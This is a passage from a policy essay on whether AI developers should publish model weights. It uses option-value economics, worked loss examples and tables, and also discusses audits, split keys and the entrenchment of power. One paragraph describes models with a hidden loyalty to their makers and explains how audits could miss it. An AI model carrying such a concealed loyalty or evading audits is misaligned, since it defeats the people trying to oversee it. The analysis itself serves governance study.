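Governments could also build public computing centers where universities, newspapers and small companies run models of their own choosing. This would address the main weakness of open weights, which is that many institutions lack the computing to run them. A center with 1,600 suitable chips could run a copy of K3 for each of a hundred institutions. Nolan reports that the European Commission proposed in June to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. That is growth of 17 to 25 percent a year, so the EU's share of the world's capacity will rise only if other regions grow more slowly. The Commission hadn't settled how to finance the plan, and the economist Cristina Caffarra called the wider package "very feeble".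 Sandra Wachter of Oxford University would rather have Europe develop smaller models that need less computing. Even at a well-funded center, the managers could turn away the government's critics unless they are independent.

Outside audits could detect a model's hidden loyalty to its makers, a danger that neither competition nor computing addresses. Auditors could inspect the weights, training data and training code on the developer's premises. They could then record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later use it to check that the army or the public received the same model. But the audit could miss a well-hidden loyalty, and the developer might retrain the model the following week, so each new version would need another inspection. A government could also choose auditors who know what it wants them to find. And an audit can't help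 when the model is openly loyal to a leader.

That last danger calls for shared legal control, under which several independent bodies must agree before anyone uses the most powerful systems for policing or war. Engineers can support such a law by splitting a model's digital key among the bodies. If there are three of them, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to a would-be dictator, the chance that all three do is 0.1 percent. If the same president appoints all three, that chance could be close to 10 percent. Adding bodies makes abuse harder but the system less reliable. With five, each unavailable 5 percent of the time, a rule that all must agree would block even legitimate use in an emergency about 23 percent of the time. Officials would then want a way to bypass the rule, which a dictator could also use.

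A ruler who controls the courts and the police can cancel guaranteed access, dismiss the auditors and seize the keys. Published weights are harder to take away, but the ruler can still seize the data centers. Opponents would then have to run their copies on whatever chips they could hide or rent abroad.

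## Choosing between two outcomes that may be permanent

A developer must decide whether to publish a finished model's weights before anyone knows how hard defense will be. If it publishes them and attack turns out to be much easier than defense, nobody can recall the copies. If it withholds them and defense turns out to be manageable, the public has needlessly lost a check on concentrated power and may not get another chance at one. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on land that nobody could restore afterwards.

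### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers developments that permanently destroy a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) discusses a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Both papers found that planners who compare only average outcomes choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Such comparisons ignore that planners who keep the forest can decide again later, with better information. Arrow and Fisher called the value of this opportunity quasi-option value.

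*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain very valuable genetic material. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it for farms is worth 140. At even odds, a government that commits now to preserving the forest forever gets 190 on average. A government that waits gets 230 on average, because if it learns that the material isn't there, it can clear the forest and get 140 instead of 60.

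Waiting can still be a mistake. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected an economist who had confused the value of the information gained by waiting with the net benefit of delay. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, that information always has some value, but delay also has drawbacks that can outweigh it.

### A worked decision

Let θ be the chance that the world is offense-dominant, and M the loss from publishing the model if it is. Withholding the model costs C in either world, because power becomes more concentrated, and C is smaller than M. Publishing in a defense-dominant world costs nothing. Waiting until the truth is known costs w. A developer that has to choose now picks the cheaper option, so its expected loss is

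smaller of θM and C

A developer that waits will withhold the model if the world is offense-dominant and publish it otherwise. Its expected loss is

w + θC

Suppose θ is 0.2, M is 100 and C is 10. The expected loss is 20 from publishing now and 10 from withholding, so withholding is the better immediate choice. Waiting has an expected loss of w + 2, so it is better than withholding if w is below 8. These numbers, and those in the table, are illustrative.

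| Chance of an offense-dominant world (θ) | Cost of publishing now | Cost of withholding now | Most that waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 1 |

If the delay works as the model assumes, waiting is most valuable at 10 percent, where publishing and withholding look equally bad. It is worth little to people who are already nearly certain, so confident supporters and opponents of open release can both reasonably regard further study as a waste of time.

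### Learning without publishing

Waiting rarely resolves uncertainty by itself. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without developing the land from information that only development provides. Biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill wells to find out whether a field contains enough oil. If only development provides the information, the case for some development is stronger.

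*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) applies this distinction to AI. In its model, a regulator discovers harm only if people use the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, there is a 20 percent chance that it also does damage of 4, and both periods count equally. If the regulator can reverse adoption, it should allow full adoption at once and stop if harm appears. If it can't, it should allow only about two-thirds of full adoption in the first period, because any damage from that adoption will continue in the second.

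A closed model is close to Gans's reversible case, because its developer can withdraw it. By offering it to the public, the developer learns a lot about the model's abilities and its users' intentions, but less about how hospitals or software makers would cope if attackers had copies that nobody monitored. Earlier releases of weaker open models provide some evidence of this. Defenders have learned a lot about patching from GLM-5.3, but almost nothing about pandemics.

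In the worked example, the delay is worth at most 2 instead of 8 if it has only a one in four chance of revealing which world this is. If nobody runs any tests, the delay is worth nothing. Someone who proposes a year's delay should therefore say which experiments will take place in that time, who will pay for them and what result would lead to publication.

### What others do during the delay

The model includes only one decision-maker, the developer. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, notes that competition can reduce the value of waiting, because a company that delays may lose its place in the market. A competitor can also make the irreversible choice for everyone by releasing dangerous weights.

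Suppose there is an even chance that another developer publishes an equivalent model during the delay, and that otherwise nobody does. With the original numbers, the expected loss from publishing now is still 20. The expected loss from withholding permanently is now 15, and from waiting it is 11 plus w, so waiting is the best choice only if w is below 4. If the other developer is certain to publish, waiting has no benefit, and publishing and withholding lead to the same loss. In practice, a few months' delay could still be useful if defenders worked on patches or vaccines in the meantime, although no single developer controls how long the delay lasts.

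A leading AI company or government keeps getting stronger during the delay, unlike the forest, which stays as it is while biologists study it. Suppose there is an even chance that a few leaders entrench their power so firmly that publishing the weights afterwards no longer helps. This also cuts the value of waiting from 8 to 4.

Climate policy involves a similar choice. The MIT economist Pindyck explains that there is reason to cut emissions early, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but also reason to wait, because money spent on cutting them can't be recovered. He finds the net effect ambiguous. Irreversibility alone can't settle the question about open weights either, because both sides can point to an outcome that may be permanent.

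#### A speed limit

Developers could also publish gradually. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. The company may care less about harm than society does, or gain more from success. They prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows, by capping how fast the company can expand and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. In a version of the model where society can reduce the danger over time, the cap also gives people time to do so.

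Developers can't publish weights to only some internet users, so the cap would have to apply to what published models can do, and rise as society showed that it could cope with earlier ones. The proof assumes a regulator who acts in society's interest and can enforce the cap. But people who fear concentrated power doubt the regulator's motives, and no single regulator controls both Chinese and American developers.

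### How permanent entrenched power is

The historical record suggests that entrenched power is often reversible, unlike the release of a popular model, because no one can delete every copy. According to V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy around the world, 46 percent of the slides toward autocracy that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended with democracy breaking down and then recovering. On average, recovery came within five years of the start of the slide. Over the last 30 years, democracy returned after 54 percent of breakdowns. A country therefore has a reasonable chance of getting rid of an autocrat, although some of the restored democracies were fragile and many people suffered in the meantime.

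But those autocrats all depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, and they all grew old. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that AI far more advanced than today's could remove these limits. A ruler could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in several places. As later versions learned and changed, the ruler could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Longer lifespans or digital copies of the ruler might remove the problem of succession. If the regime controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign rival to overthrow it.

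MacAskill doesn't think a regime would need all of this at the start. A government that can hold on for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last and the government had a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 48 percent chance of surviving the first seven, which total 1,270 years. If it instead had a 90 percent chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000. So the danger depends heavily on whether rulers get better at keeping power the longer they have it.

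There is no direct evidence for such a process, since the technology doesn't exist. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as a weak point of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, though that would not help people living under it before then. His more practical objection is that the institutions MacAskill wants, which would be strong enough to keep one set of values from crowding out the rest, would themselves require a good deal of central power.

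Publishing a model's weights is permanent in that the file survives, but the danger can fade if defenders patch the flaws that the model can exploit or install air filters that stop the viruses it can help make. Any deaths before then are still irreversible. A group's hold on power is not permanent at first, but it may become so as it becomes entrenched.

Publication becomes irreversible within days, while there is usually some warning before a ruling group entrenches itself. This difference favors withholding the weights, because a public that saw the warning could still demand their release. But that would work only if someone outside the ruling group had a copy and was free to publish it, which is a good reason to let independent institutions in several countries hold copies before any crisis.

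MacAskill also points out that defense dominance can freeze the distribution of power. If everyone can easily hold what they have, whoever is ahead at the start may stay ahead. Withholding could therefore do more harm in a defense-dominant world than in an offense-dominant one. If the harm there is 30 instead of 10, withholding immediately does an average harm of 26, compared with 20 for publishing immediately, so a developer that can't wait should publish. Waiting also becomes more valuable, and is worthwhile if w is below 18, but only if the leaders don't entrench themselves first.

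### Extinction and permanent tyranny

Some people think the losses are too large for this kind of arithmetic. If M is human extinction, it could be 100,000 times as large as C, and then even a one in 100,000 chance of an offense-dominant world would be enough to rule out publication. But a supporter of open release can similarly argue that if C is a tyranny that lasts forever, it might be larger than M. The developer should then publish in either world, and learning which one it is in couldn't change its decision.

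In both versions, one choice risks the worst conceivable outcome and the other only an ordinary harm. It is fairer to compare how much a release changes the chance of each disaster. Suppose extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, and publishing a model raises the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 but lowers the chance of permanent tyranny by three in 10,000. Publishing is then better, though withholding would be better if publishing lowered the chance of tyranny by only one in 20,000. Nobody can measure such small changes, but framing the question this way stops either side from winning just by describing a more terrible outcome.

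A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity, so those who oppose open release because of extinction risk have to explain how a pandemic would kill everybody. Those who support open release as a safeguard against permanent tyranny have to explain how it would prevent one, since open weights do little to stop a head of state whose army's AI obeys him.

MacAskill doubts that extinction is uniquely permanent, even when judged by its effects on the very distant future. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. This may weaken the case for treating extinction as infinitely worse than tyranny, but only for someone who cares more about whether a civilization exists than about who is in it. Most people would also weigh the billions of deaths that extinction would involve.

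### The dispute over precaution

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that uncertainty is not a reason to withhold models. It says governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no measure with fewer drawbacks could reduce. Estimates of that risk would have to meet a minimum standard of confidence. Without such a policy, the article warns, workers and small businesses will have to rent their AI tools, or "digital plows," from a handful of companies in a new kind of feudalism.

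The article rightly argues that vague rules burden open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer can comply with uncertain liability or licensing rules by monitoring its customers, but an open developer has no customers to monitor. A precautionary rule that seems neutral can therefore drive open models away from the frontier without anyone deciding to ban them. The article also accepts more safeguards than its title suggests. Governments could require outside testing before release and a written decision that considers the known risks, and could ban tools with no plausible lawful use. The article concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model if they discover its dangers too late.

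That concession is the main problem for a high standard of evidence. When the article appeared in August 2025, its author could write that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 made that judgment out of date within about a year. The evidence in cybersecurity arrived while people could still repair most of the damage, but the first conclusive evidence in biology might be a pandemic.

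The worked example suggests that the evidence a government requires should depend on how bad the harm could be. Withholding is the better immediate choice whenever θ is above C/M, which is 10 percent with the original numbers. A government that insisted on being at least 50 percent sure before withholding would publish when θ was 40 percent, and accept an expected loss of 40 to avoid a loss of 10. But if a model could do damage of only 15, the threshold would be 67 percent, and AI Frontiers' demand for strong evidence would be about right.

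Low confidence in an estimate is also no reason to treat the danger as smaller. Suppose two equally credible experts put θ at zero and at 40 percent. The average is 20 percent, so publishing now has the same expected loss as if both had said 20 percent. The disagreement is a reason to investigate, because finding out which expert is right could change the decision.

Defenders of openness have a stronger reply: these numbers are guesses, often made by people who work for closed developers or for governments that want control. Such guesses can easily drift upward if nobody has to justify them, and requiring published evidence would limit this. However, the warning about digital feudalism is also a forecast, and AI Frontiers doesn't hold it to the same standard. An even-handed rule would require evidence of both dangers and let independent testers examine closed models, so that the models' owners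 aren't the only people able to supply it.

Passing a test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous, but it may not lower it enough when the stakes are high. If θ starts at 20 percent and a test detects 80 percent of dangerous models without raising false alarms, a model that passes still has nearly a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. That is below the 10 percent threshold for publishing when M is 100. If M were 1,000, the threshold would be 1 percent, and the developer would need a better test.

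### Deciding one capability at a time

So far this section has treated release as a choice about whole models, but a model that can answer questions about both contract law and virology isn't equally dangerous in both fields. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly different sectors of an economy should adopt a technology while society learns about its risks. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that a single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough. They study industries rather than abilities within a model, but the same reasoning suggests assessing each ability separately.

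Suppose a model has three kinds of capability, and that their costs simply add up. The numbers are again invented.

| Capability | θ | M | C | Cost of publishing now | Cost of withholding now | Most that waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and political research | 1% | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Hacking | 30% | 30 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Virology | 60% | 100 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 0.4 |

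If the developer has to publish or withhold the whole model, it withholds it, because publishing leads to a loss of 69.2 and withholding to a loss of 19. If it can separate the capabilities, it publishes the legal research and withholds the other two, for a total loss of 9.2. Separating them removes most of the dilemma, and waiting is worthwhile mainly for hacking, where publishing now and withholding now lead to about the same loss.

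In actual models, dangerous abilities are hard to separate cleanly from harmless ones. Researchers have tested filtering and removable knowledge mostly on small models, and an attacker can still supply the missing documents. A model that is better at reading, planning and interpreting experiments can do more with those documents, so filtering may protect less as general ability improves. Several harmless skills can also combine into a dangerous one. For example, a model that can diagnose a failed cell culture from a photograph and suggest corrections would help a medical student and a terrorist in much the same way.

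Someone also has to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. A government could start with creating pandemic viruses and later add political persuasion or strategic planning, which an opposition party would need as much as the government does. A short list with a published reason for each entry would be harder to abuse, especially if courts or several countries had to approve any addition.

Hacking would remain difficult even with a trustworthy list, because defenders and ordinary programmers need much the same skills as attackers.
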